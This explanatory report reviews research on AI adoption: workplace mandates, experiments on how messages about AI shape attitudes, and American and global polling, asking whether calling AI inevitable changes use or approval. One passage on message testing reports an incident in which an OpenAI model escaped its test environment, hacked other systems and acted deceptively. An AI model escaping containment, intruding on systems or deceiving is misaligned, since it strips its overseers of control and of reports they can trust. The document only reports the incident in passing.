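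### Whether it matters who sets the norm

People may also worry about being blamed for an unusual choice at work. Kornowicz and colleagues analysed answers from 245 people in an experiment about a new consultant's failed report.

On a five-point scale, using AI instead of asking a senior analyst added an average of 0.89 points of regret, while going against the usual practice added 0.25. Using AI added 1.14 points when people normally asked the analyst and 0.62 when they normally used AI. Other people's use of AI therefore reduced the extra regret by almost half but did not eliminate it. Earlier experiments by Bogard and Shu, set in medicine and sports, had found that a norm of using AI could reverse the preference for human advice.

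Regret was 0.16 points higher when the newcomer had learned the usual practice from a superior instead of from colleagues, but this difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from no difference to one of about 0.36 points, which is larger than the average effect of breaking the norm, so they don't show that superiors and colleagues have equal influence. The superior in the story also never asked anyone to use AI. Kornowicz and colleagues deliberately left out approval and disapproval to isolate the effect of what other people do, but a real manager's approval may matter a great deal.

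A planned Australian trial comes closer to testing approval. In *Gaps in Generative AI Adoption*, Incekara-Hafalir and Li (2025) proposed to tell some of 300 university students how much employers value AI skills. They would then measure what the students would pay for an AI course, how much they planned to use AI and whether they thought hidden use was morally acceptable. The registration, last updated in November 2025, lists no results.

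### When salespeople had to use an algorithm

An employer can also make people use AI without first changing what they think of it. *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption* examines what happened when a Chinese online education company did this. Two of the study's co-authors contributed to university articles about it. Jiankun Sun wrote *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* for Imperial College London, and Xinyu Cao gave an interview for *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* from CUHK Business School.

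The company's salespeople booked trial lessons for prospective students. They could choose a teacher from a list or let an algorithm choose one. They used the algorithm for only about a fifth of bookings, and tended to save it for the students least likely to buy. Sun describes this as a vicious cycle, because using the algorithm for the least promising students makes its results look worse, which discourages salespeople from using it for more promising ones.

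For three weeks in May and June 2019, the company randomly divided 171 salespeople into three groups. It made 59 use the algorithm for every booking, prevented 53 from using it, and let the other 59 choose. Cao, Hu and colleagues show in their appendices that the software stopped displaying a list of teachers to salespeople who had to use the algorithm, so they couldn't pretend to use it and then book by hand.

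In the month after the experiment, being forced to use the algorithm raised its use by 15.8 percentage points relative to the group that could choose. This was an increase of roughly three-quarters from a starting level of about 21% of bookings. Imperial's article calls the rise "almost 16%", which makes it sound smaller than it was.

Among the salespeople who had been forced to use the algorithm for three weeks, those whose conversion rates (the share of bookings that led to a purchase) had risen most during that time increased their use most. The group that could choose showed no such link. Cao and her colleagues argue that habit alone can't explain this pattern, because everyone in the first group had used the algorithm for the same three weeks and habit would have affected them all in much the same way. The salespeople who had been forced to use the algorithm also began giving it more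 of their best leads. The researchers conclude that these salespeople had learned from experience that it worked better than they had thought.

Experience seems to have mattered, but the salespeople may have drawn the wrong lesson from it. The algorithm did not significantly improve conversion rates, which rose during the experiment by an average of 1.6 percentage points both among those who had to use it and among those who could choose. Someone in the first group could easily have credited the algorithm with a company-wide rise or a lucky three weeks. The researchers inferred the salespeople's beliefs from their behaviour, so they can't show how accurate those beliefs were.

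Staff turnover probably doesn't explain the result. Although 30 of the 171 people left during the three weeks, they left at similar rates in all three groups, and the effect was slightly larger when the researchers compared the same people before and after.

Imperial's headline advice to force employees to use AI is too broad for this evidence. The algorithm did one narrow task about as well as the salespeople and saved them effort. It was not generative AI, and nobody had to check its writing for mistakes. A few weeks of compulsory use should also teach people when a tool is bad. Cao herself warns that pressure without a clear explanation could increase resistance, which would be consistent with research on reactance.

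### When an employer counts queries

A longer mandate at a medical-device company in China had more mixed results. Gong and colleagues found that only 14.8% of the office and sales staff tried the company's AI assistant in the first month. The company then required 200 queries a month, with a warning for the first failure and a 200-yuan fine for repeated failures. Three months later, 59.1% had tried the assistant.

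Many employees seem to have aimed for the monthly target of 200 queries. Of those who used the assistant in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Use rose sharply just before the end of the month. The salespeople at the education company could not have adjusted their use to meet a target in this way, because they could use the algorithm only to make real bookings.

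After staff complained, the company cut the target to 100. Branches made the change at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had switched with those that hadn't. The lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per employee per month, 26 of which were repeated or off-task. Useful queries did not fall significantly, and monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%, though the sales figures came from only eight branches. The study compared a high target with a lower one, so it can't show how staff would have performed with no target.

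### Surveys of resistance, and who paid for them

Some surveys suggest that workers are actively resisting AI. WRITER (2026), a company that sells AI agents to businesses, reported that 29% of employees, and 44% of those in Generation Z, admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy.

WRITER's examples of sabotage include refusing to use AI, using unapproved tools and entering company information into public ones. An employee who secretly uses a chatbot she prefers to the official one would therefore count as a saboteur, even if she likes AI. All 1,200 employees in the survey already used generative AI at work, so the survey left out anyone who refused to use it at all. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) reports that 30% of those who admitted sabotage said they were afraid of losing their jobs to AI, and 28% were worried about security.

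WalkMe's *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026) reports that 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools and done a task by hand at least once in the past 30 days, and that another 33% had not used AI at all. WalkMe, which is owned by SAP and sells products that help staff use workplace software, calls these results "outright rejection". But the 54% would include someone who uses AI every day and writes one difficult email herself. The CUHK article turns the figure into the much stronger claim that more than half of white-collar employees "abandon their AI tools". In the same survey, at least 45% of workers had used AI tools that their employer had not approved.

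Both companies could gain from these findings, since an executive who fears sabotage or wasted spending may pay for help. This is a reason to look closely at what the companies chose to count, though it doesn't make the answers false.

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a better guide to AI use because it draws on a random sample of American employees. Gallup also markets advice on AI to employers, but its questions are plainer. In August 2026, 32% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a week, up from 28% in February. Another 21% used it less often, but at least a few times a year. About half said their employer had brought in AI tools.

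Gallup calls managers' support the strongest driver of adoption. Employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI were 1.7 times as likely to use it frequently. But managers may encourage AI where it is already useful, so the figure doesn't show that encouragement would increase use elsewhere.

None of these figures compares employees who have to use AI with similar employees who can choose, so they are poor evidence about resistance to mandates in particular. They do suggest that many employees who don't use AI simply avoid it, without sabotaging it. Gallup asked people why they didn't use the AI tools they had at work, and 46% said they preferred to keep working the way they did, according to Fortune (2026). The salespeople at the education company might have said the same before they had to try the algorithm.

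## Experiments on how messages about AI change attitudes

A researcher could test whether inevitability framing changes attitudes by telling a randomly chosen group that AI adoption will happen whatever anyone chooses, and telling another that it depends on what people choose. Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the web in December 2026 found no experiment that had done this. Researchers have instead varied what they tell people about when AI will arrive, what it will do to jobs or the environment, and whether anyone can fix its faults. Their results are only indirect evidence on whether the inevitability claim changes attitudes.

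The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. One group of accountants could read an article about AI that ends by predicting that every firm will use it. A second group could read the same article with a different ending, which says that firms are still deciding and some have decided against it. A control group would read about something else, to show which ending had an effect. About 400 people in each group would be enough to detect a fairly small effect. The researcher should ask all three groups what they think of AI, whether they plan to use it and what they believe other accountants do.

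Researchers sometimes repeat the inevitability claim themselves. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* says that adopting AI arguably "won't be optional in the near future", though its experiment measured trust in AI advances, not the effect of that claim. The researchers gave 744 Americans newspaper excerpts about AI advances in language, medicine and personal relationships, and 747 others excerpts about advances without AI in the same fields. People trusted the AI advances less, especially in relationships. The excerpts also differed in other ways. For example, on language, one group read about ChatGPT and the other about how babies learn to talk.

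The experiment closest to a direct test is by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and randomly gave most of them one of three statements by an imaginary politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain, described both sets of effects and promised both kinds of policy.

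Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement lowered this share by 2.6 percentage points, while the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0. The balanced statement may have made people more interested in shaping the future by calling it uncertain, but it also mentioned job losses, which could explain the whole increase. The uncertainty it described was about whether AI would help or harm people, and none of the statements said that people could turn AI down.

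Battiston and colleagues also asked people whether they would sign a real petition on Change.org. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement reduced the share willing to sign by about 3 percentage points, even though the balanced statement increased demand for political action.

### Why "soon" is not "certain"

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a March 2024 survey of 2,440 American adults by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. One group was told this would happen by 2026, another by 2030 and the third by 2060. A fourth group read no forecast.

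Together, the forecasts modestly increased worry about losing jobs to technology. They did not meaningfully change when people expected job losses or how much they supported government responses such as retraining and a universal basic income. It is less clear whether an earlier date worried people more. According to UC Merced, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, yet only the forecast for 2060, the most distant date, significantly raised worry about job loss. These findings are hard to reconcile, so the safest reading is that the date made little difference.

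Predicting that something will happen soon is different from claiming that it is certain. Astronomers can be certain of an eclipse forty years away, while rain forecast for this afternoon may never fall. Similarly, one person could expect human-level AI next year and still think a school could refuse to use it, while another could think it is fifty years away and that nothing can stop it.

Changing a forecast's date can also change how certain it sounds, and a later date can sound more certain. A sceptical reader in 2024 might have given AI a 5% chance of replacing most professionals by 2026 and a 70% chance of doing so by 2060 (both figures invented). The people who read the earliest date would then have been the least sure that the change was coming. Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast raised worry because it seemed more credible, though they did not test this. If they are right,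 the result would count against the idea that believing a change is certain helps people accept it, although people can worry about their jobs without thinking any worse of AI.

### Good and bad news about the environment

Messages about what AI does can change beliefs a lot. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave most of 2,142 Americans a short positive or negative text on AI and the environment, while a control group read neither. The positive texts were mainly about saving energy in buildings. The negative ones described AI's electricity use and compared it to that of whole countries.

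The table shows how each kind of text changed the average answer compared with the control group. All scales run from −100 to 100, and positive numbers mean more of whatever the row describes.

| Outcome | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Belief that AI will benefit humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
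| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Preference for an AI thermostat over an ordinary one | +11.2 | +2.3 (not significant) |
| Intention to use AI in future | −0.6 (not significant) | −9.3 |

Beliefs about the environment, the subject of the texts, changed most, partly because the question came close to testing comprehension. Someone who has just read that AI uses as much electricity as a country is likely to say that AI is bad for the environment, whether or not the belief lasts. Opinions about regulation changed much less. The control group already favoured stricter rules, with an average of about 42, so the negative texts also had less room to raise support.

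The study's abstract lists lower support for regulation among the effects of positive messages, but this result missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, even on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass. The effect of negative texts on support for subsidies is also fragile, because it was significant only when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

Brodeur and colleagues write that "optimism sells, but pessimism does not deter adoption". This fits their results for thermostats and other appliances, but the negative texts clearly reduced people's intentions to use AI in general. The positive texts did not increase those intentions, although they did make people more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription. The results were almost the same whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message.

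A vendor could conclude from these results that offering a specific benefit helps sell a specific product. The claim that AI is inevitable offers the customer no benefit, so the results give little reason to expect it to have the same effect.

### How managers respond to news about jobs

Managers are a useful group to study because they can encourage or discourage AI use in their teams, whatever the chief executive has announced. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, randomly assigned 1,995 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom to watch one of three videos, each about two minutes long. One summarised research on AI's productivity benefits. Another covered the jobs AI could affect and its early effects on employment. The control video gave neutral facts about AI companies, such as where their headquarters are.

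The video about jobs reduced managers' intentions to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. This unit lets researchers compare questions that use different scales:

*effect = (average after the message − average in the control group) ÷ standard deviation*

Suppose managers in the control group rate their plans to adopt AI at 3.8 out of 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 (both figures are invented). An effect of −0.45 standard deviations would lower the average by 0.45 × 0.9, or about 0.4 points, to 3.4, which is still on the favourable side of the scale.

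Merritt and colleagues also report that about two in three managers who watched the video about jobs scored below the control group's average, compared with one in two in the control group. Half of the managers who watched the video would have scored below that average anyway, so this does not mean that two-thirds of them changed their minds.

The managers planned to use less AI, which is surprising because learning that software can do employees' work gives a manager a financial reason to buy it. They also lowered their staffing intentions by 0.2 standard deviations, and saw fewer benefits and more risks in AI. Merritt and colleagues think the managers were trying to keep things as they were. The effects were larger among managers who had been expecting to hire.

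The productivity video had no significant average effect, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Most of the managers were probably already familiar with its message. More than 70% already felt positive about AI, and about three-quarters said their teams used it at least weekly. The video did increase advocacy among managers whose teams used AI little or whose executives supported it less.

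Claims that AI is inevitable often come with talk of lost jobs, as in Rometty's remark that people who use AI will replace those who don't. If managers respond to such remarks as they did to the video, executives who make them could be slowing the adoption they want. But managers who watched the video could still think that holding back would protect their teams. A manager who believed that AI was coming regardless might see no point in that, so the inevitability claim could weaken or even reverse the effect.

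### Fatalism about bias

An older experiment tested a message its researchers called "fatalism", but the message was not that people would have to adopt AI. In January 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz surveyed about 500 Americans with management experience (*The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, 2020). Each person read two business cases, one about hiring and one about lending, and said whether the company should adopt an algorithm that treated men and women unequally.

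Between the two cases, a third of the participants read an essay from *Fortune* arguing that nobody can fully rid AI of bias. Another third read an essay from *Harvard Business Review* arguing that a biased algorithm may still be less biased than people, and the rest read neither. The *Fortune* essay lowered recommendations to adopt the algorithm by 0.28 standard deviations, while the *Harvard Business Review* essay raised them by 0.19.

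People who read the *Fortune* essay also thought lawsuits and bad publicity were more likely. According to Cowgill and colleagues, the essay discouraged adoption even though the algorithms in the cases produced less unequal results than the human decisions they would replace.

The managers' response makes sense if they thought the bias was unavoidable but the algorithm was not, just as someone who hears that a car's brakes will always be unreliable can buy a different car. The claim that AI is inevitable implies that people have no such choice, so the experiment can't show how they respond to that claim. It does show that calling something about AI unavoidable doesn't necessarily make people accept AI.

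A message can also present AI as both dangerous and inevitable. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) found more support for AI among people who read about it as "social progress" than among those who read about it as "Pandora's box". Pandora's box, like Dally's genie, stands for something nobody can put back. But it also stands for danger, and readers may have responded only to the danger.

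A more recent project by the FrameWorks Institute, a think tank that studies how to communicate about social issues, set out to make people feel less helpless about AI. The institute says on its website that it wants to move away from narratives of "inevitable harms". Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends telling people that AI has no human awareness and that people are involved at every stage of making and using it.

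The recent report relies on older fieldwork. According to the FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement, the three survey experiments, with 7,867 American adults, ran between July 2022 and March 2023. Researchers also interviewed 50 people in December 2022 and another 50 in August 2024, and held focus groups with 36 people in August 2023. At least one of these dates is probably wrong, because the supplement also says the focus groups helped shape the surveys.

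None of the 32 messages in the surveys compared "AI is inevitable" with "AI is open to choice". Two came fairly close, describing a system rigged in favour of corporations or the wealthy and adding that "it doesn't have to be this way". The published graphs include no results for either message. The surveys' closest measure of fatalism was a question about whether people were confident that society could reduce bias in AI, but the graphs leave that out too.

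In the closest published result, two messages about human involvement reduced agreement that AI doesn't need people, by 4.4% and 6.2%, though one of these changes was only marginally significant. With 32 messages and a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two significant results on each outcome (32 × 0.05 = 1.6), so small effects like these need to be replicated.

The interviews and focus groups are more encouraging but weaker as evidence. Some participants first described AI as a force that might take over society, then, after reading that it had no consciousness, talked about it as a technology people could control. They may have been repeating what the researchers had just told them. The reassurance is also questionable, because software can be hard to control without being conscious.

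### Which forecasts people believe

In the summer of 2026, the consultancy Engagious was testing messages in favour of AI regulation with groups of conservatives and liberals. During the testing, details emerged of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. People call this the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models.

In July, the consultancy Engagious cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei to try to persuade liberals and conservatives that AI could cause a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August it described the Hugging Face incident instead, and *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it changed other parts of the message as well,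 so the incident may not explain the whole effect.

Participants also disbelieved many claims in an optimistic script about AI's benefits for health, food and the economy. If people doubt executives' warnings and promises this much, they may also doubt their claims that AI is inevitable. People who don't trust the speaker may take *inevitable* to mean only that AI is likely, or that somebody is selling it.

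Distant forecasts may also be less effective than familiar concerns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that the ones about jobs and children mobilised them most and the ones about existential risk least.

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed American voters quotations without naming the speakers. Of these voters, 32% agreed with Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 60% agreed with Pope Leo that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment. This agreement is not evidence that the quotations changed anyone's mind, since voters may have held these opinions for years. None of the quotations called AI inevitable.

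### One message and years of advertising

| Study | Message | Sample | Outcome | Effect | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues | Optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement | 11,418 people in three countries | Wanting politicians to intervene | −2.6, +6.7 or +4.0 percentage points | Same survey |
| Menon and Zhang, from UC Merced | AI could replace many workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060 | 2,440 Americans | Worry about job loss | Modest rise overall | Same survey |
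| Brodeur and colleagues | Positive or negative text about the environment | 2,142 Americans | Intention to use AI | No significant change, or −9.3 on a 200-point scale | Same survey |
| Merritt and colleagues | Video about job losses or productivity | 1,995 managers | Intention to adopt or advocate AI | −0.4 to −0.5 standard deviations, or no significant change | Same survey |
| Cowgill and colleagues | Essay calling AI bias unavoidable | About 500 Americans with management experience | Recommending an algorithm | −0.28 standard deviations | Same survey |
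| FrameWorks Institute | People are involved at every stage of AI | Part of a survey of 3,379 Americans | Belief that AI doesn't need people | −4.4% or −6.2% | Same survey |

None of these results shows whether an effect lasted even a week. Persistence matters a great deal for advertising, because a small effect that lasts can build up. Suppose a message improves someone's attitude by *e*, she sees a new one every month, and a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives from one month to the next. After *n* messages the total effect is

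*e*(1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹) = *e*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*)

In an example with invented figures, people receive one message a month, and each message shifts their attitudes by 0.1 standard deviations. If half the effect survives each month, the total after two years is only 0.2 standard deviations. If 90% survives, the total is about 0.92, which would be a very large effect. A survey taken just after the first message would find an effect of 0.1 in both cases.

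A single message can also seem weak because people have already heard it many times. The managers who watched the productivity video may have already become enthusiastic through years of similar claims, so two more minutes could add little. Because the control group had heard those claims too, the experiment measures the effect of one more message, not the total effect of AI marketing. Advertising can also work through other people, as when a viewer buys a subscription and her friends notice, and an online survey would miss that effect.

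Surveys might also exaggerate the effects of messages, for equally good reasons. Researchers pay participants to read, and the FrameWorks Institute kept each message on the screen for at least 30 seconds, whereas most people skip an advertisement as soon as they can. If only one in ten viewers watches attentively, an effect of 0.1 among them averages 0.01 across all viewers. Outside a survey, people also hear from critics, colleagues and the news. Hearing repeatedly that AI is inevitable might also annoy someone who found the claim persuasive at first.

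Survey answers can also be a poor guide to behavior. In the study by Battiston and colleagues, about 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% signed one on the website, even though the survey gave them the link. Managers who tell a researcher they will adopt less AI may also fail to follow through, especially if their own bosses are counting AI queries.

A large employer could run a much better test by sending half its offices, chosen at random, a year of newsletters describing AI as inevitable, and sending the other half newsletters with the same facts but without that claim. Six months after the last issue, it could ask staff in both groups what they thought of AI and count how often they used it when not required to.

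## Public opinion as AI use has grown

Americans use AI far more than they did three years ago, but their opinion of it has not improved. Polls differ on whether it has worsened, depending on the pollster and the year the comparison starts from.

### Use and approval in the United States

Pew Research Center has some of the longest-running figures. Since 2021 it has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Since 2023 it has also asked about ChatGPT. The table combines figures on attitudes from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) with figures on use from *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

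| Year | Use ChatGPT | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Not asked | 37% | 18% |
| 2022 | Not asked | 38% | 15% |
| 2023 | 18% | 52% | 10% |
| 2024 | 23% | 51% | 11% |
| 2025 | 34% | 50% | 10% |
| 2026 | 44% (February) | 52% (June) | 9% (June) |

Americans' concern about AI rose mostly before their use of it did. Concern increased by 14 percentage points between 2022 and 2023, when fewer than one in five Americans had used ChatGPT. It has hardly changed since, although the share who have used ChatGPT has more than doubled.

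Pew changed both questions slightly. In 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition. Until 2025 it asked, "Have you ever used ChatGPT?", but in 2026 it asked which of several chatbots people ever use. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 could answer yes to the old question and no to the new one, so the change is more likely to understate growth than to overstate it.

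Gallup found a different pattern. In *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in May 2026. Opinion has soured since 2025 but is almost the same as it was in 2023.

*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports the sharpest fall in approval. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. But the share expecting more good fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so much of the change may have come from people making up their minds. Over the same period, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%.

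### How the wording changes the answer

The Our World in Data article *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys from 2026. It leaves out polls that anyone can sign up for, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel the same question.

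All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones. The table shows four of the surveys, and the fifth came from the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

| Pollster and dates | What it asked about | Negative | Positive | In the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 22–28 | Concern or excitement about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| Gallup and Bentley University, May 4–11 | Whether AI does more harm or good | 39% | 9% | 52% |
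| Quinnipiac, March 19–23 | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 55% | 34% | No middle answer |
| Ipsos, October 9–13 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | No middle answer |

The share of positive answers ranges from 9% to 42%, largely because many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. Mild optimists seem especially likely to do so. Among people who took a side, 85% were negative in Pew's survey and 58% in Ipsos's. The surveys also asked about different subjects, so the middle answer may not explain the whole gap.

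Opinion is more evenly divided when pollsters ask people about themselves. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that in the same Ipsos poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. People also worry less about their own jobs than about jobs in general. Quinnipiac found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed Americans were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete.

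Question wording mattered much less when polls asked about the speed of AI development. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the pace is about right and 8% said it is too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Pew had found in February that 63% said "too quickly", even though its poll offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose.

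### Whether people think anyone can stop AI

No pollster seems to have asked Americans directly whether AI's spread is inevitable. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) comes closest, reporting that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it. People can hold that preference without expecting a slowdown to happen.

RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* says the public sees AI's expansion as "all but inevitable". It bases this on an Ipsos question about what people expect, but people can expect something and still think it can be prevented. A nurse may expect her hospital to close next year and still campaign to keep it open.

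The same problem affects a finding in Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026), which surveyed 1,741 voters that February. In the survey, 70% expected AI to make their lives significantly different within five years. One woman did come close to the inevitability claim, calling AI "a can of worms we've opened that we can't close". She expected huge unemployment, so believing AI was irreversible had not made her like it.

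A pollster could ask people to choose between two statements: "AI will spread to most workplaces whatever voters and governments decide" and "How far AI spreads depends on what voters and governments decide". Repeating the question every year would show whether more people were coming to believe that AI is inevitable.

### AI that people did not ask for

Some of the growth in use comes from people who would rather avoid AI. Change Research asked voters to describe how they use it, and many who avoid AI complained that companies force it on them through search engines and built-in features. One young man wrote that he had "no option to not use it" because Google answers his searches with AI. A woman had switched search engines and email services to avoid it. People of different ages and parties made such complaints, but Change Research does not report what percentage did.

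People often encounter AI without seeking it out. In February 2026, 60% of adults told Pew they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they had. Since 49% used chatbots, at least 11% of adults read the summaries without using a chatbot. Some of them may find the summaries useful.

Some people also use AI because their employers require it. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey from the summer of 2026, 44% of employed adults used AI for work and 31% said their job required it. If everyone who is required to use AI does so, about seven in ten people who use it for work are required to. Rutgers did not recruit its sample at random, so these figures are less reliable than Pew's. People whose jobs require AI may also enjoy using it.

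### Whether people resent the push or the technology

In MIT Technology Review's *People really hate AI, so why can’t they get enough?* (2026), Will Douglas Heaven argues that people resent companies' relentless efforts to push AI on them more than the technology itself. He notes that AI use is surging even as public opinion of it worsens. He thinks regulation and alternative products still give the public some influence. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he concludes that what comes next is not as inevitable as trillion-dollar companies imply.

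Several polls fit this argument. In February, YouGov (2026) found that most Americans think companies are investing too much in AI. Gallup found that the share who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. Pew found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. But that figure was the same in 2024, and more people (67%) now lack confidence in the government to regulate AI, so people may distrust large institutions in general.

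Reviews of employers offer some support too. *Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) describes an analysis of how workers mention AI on Glassdoor. Directors and more senior leaders were the most positive, while insurance claims adjusters were among the most negative. This would fit with the idea that people like AI more when they can impose it on others. However, software engineers were also positive on balance, even though many have employers who demand that they use AI. People with strong feelings are also probably more likely to post reviews.

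Company ratings are harder to reconcile with Heaven's argument. Google puts AI answers in front of people who only wanted to search, and Change Research's respondents complained about it by name. Yet 38% of voters viewed Google favourably and 25% unfavourably, the best result for any technology company in the survey. For OpenAI, whose chatbot people mostly have to seek out, the figures were 15% and 46%. If people's main grievance were having AI pushed on them, one would expect Google to have fared worse, although decades of goodwill from maps and email may have protected its rating.

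Many of the other complaints are about what AI does, regardless of who sells it. In the Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Quinnipiac found that 76% of Americans thought they could trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever. In the Rutgers survey, between 45% and 54% opposed any use of AI in decisions such as hiring, loans and parole. People who oppose using AI in parole decisions would presumably still oppose it if AI companies stopped advertising.

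Heaven is right that companies' behaviour causes resentment. None of these polls had respondents weigh it against their other objections, but their answers suggest that fears about jobs and safety matter at least as much.

### Opinion outside the United States

People in much of the world are less gloomy about AI than Americans are. According to *Media Monitor*, Heaven notes that opinion tends to be pessimistic in the Global North, roughly the world's richer countries, and more optimistic in the Global South. Worry about jobs is more widely shared. In a Pew survey of 37 countries, more people expected AI to cause job losses than job growth (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

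*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". Wealthy countries also differ from poorer ones in many other ways, and may have more office jobs for AI to threaten, so the pattern doesn't show that using AI makes people afraid of it.

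In the United States, people who use AI daily are about as worried about it as adults overall. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried, compared with 50% of all adults.

### Three explanations for rising use without rising approval

While companies have presented AI as inevitable, its use has grown and approval has fallen below its 2021 level. At least three explanations are possible.

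Telling people that AI is inevitable may not have changed how much they use it or like it. They may use AI because it is useful and judge it on other grounds, such as what they read about layoffs. If so, people who have often heard that AI is inevitable should use and like it about as much as similar people who have rarely heard this.

The framing may instead have led people to use AI because they see no way to avoid it. If so, many users would say that they would rather do without it, and use would drop wherever an employer or vendor lets them stop. Parents behaved somewhat like this when they offered more for AI as other teenagers' use rose, even though many of them wanted it banned. But they were responding to what other families did, not to a forecast.

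The framing may instead have made people like AI more, while a stronger force, such as fear for jobs, made them like it less. If so, among people equally worried about their jobs, those who have heard more claims that AI is inevitable should view it more favourably.

The polls on jobs give this last explanation mixed support. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points over the same months. But in Gallup's polls, the share expecting job losses barely changed between 2023 and 2025, from 75% to 73%. The share who thought AI did more harm than good still fell by nine points, so something other than expectations about jobs must have improved opinion.

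Gallup found in 2026 that 47% of people under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults. Yet the younger group was slightly less likely to expect job losses (75% against 79%). In Quinnipiac's poll, by contrast, Generation Z was the most pessimistic generation about jobs, at 81%. Fear for jobs may explain young people's more negative view of AI, but the two polls disagree on whether the young are unusually afraid.

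Even perfect polls could not choose between the three explanations, because a national trend shows only the total of everything that happened. Suppose use rises by 20 points and approval falls by 7. All the figures in this table are invented, and every row adds up to the same two totals:

| Explanation | Change in use: framing + everything else | Change in approval: framing + everything else |
|---|---|---|
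| The framing failed | 0 + 20 | 0 − 7 |
| It produced resigned use | 8 + 12 | 0 − 7 |
| It worked against a stronger force | 8 + 12 | 5 − 12 |

Nobody can fill in the table with real figures, because nobody can observe what Americans would have thought if executives had not called AI inevitable. That claim also spread as models improved, layoffs made the news and the heads of AI companies issued warnings, and any of these developments could have changed people's minds.

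National averages can also stay steady despite large, opposing shifts among different groups. In the Rutgers surveys, overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at about 46% between late 2024 and August 2026, while confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

A pollster could learn more by interviewing the same people every year and asking whether they feel able to avoid AI, whether their job requires it and whether they fear for their work. The answers would separate willing users from resigned ones. But they wouldn't show that hearing AI called inevitable had made anyone resigned, because people who already feel powerless may be more likely to notice and remember such talk.
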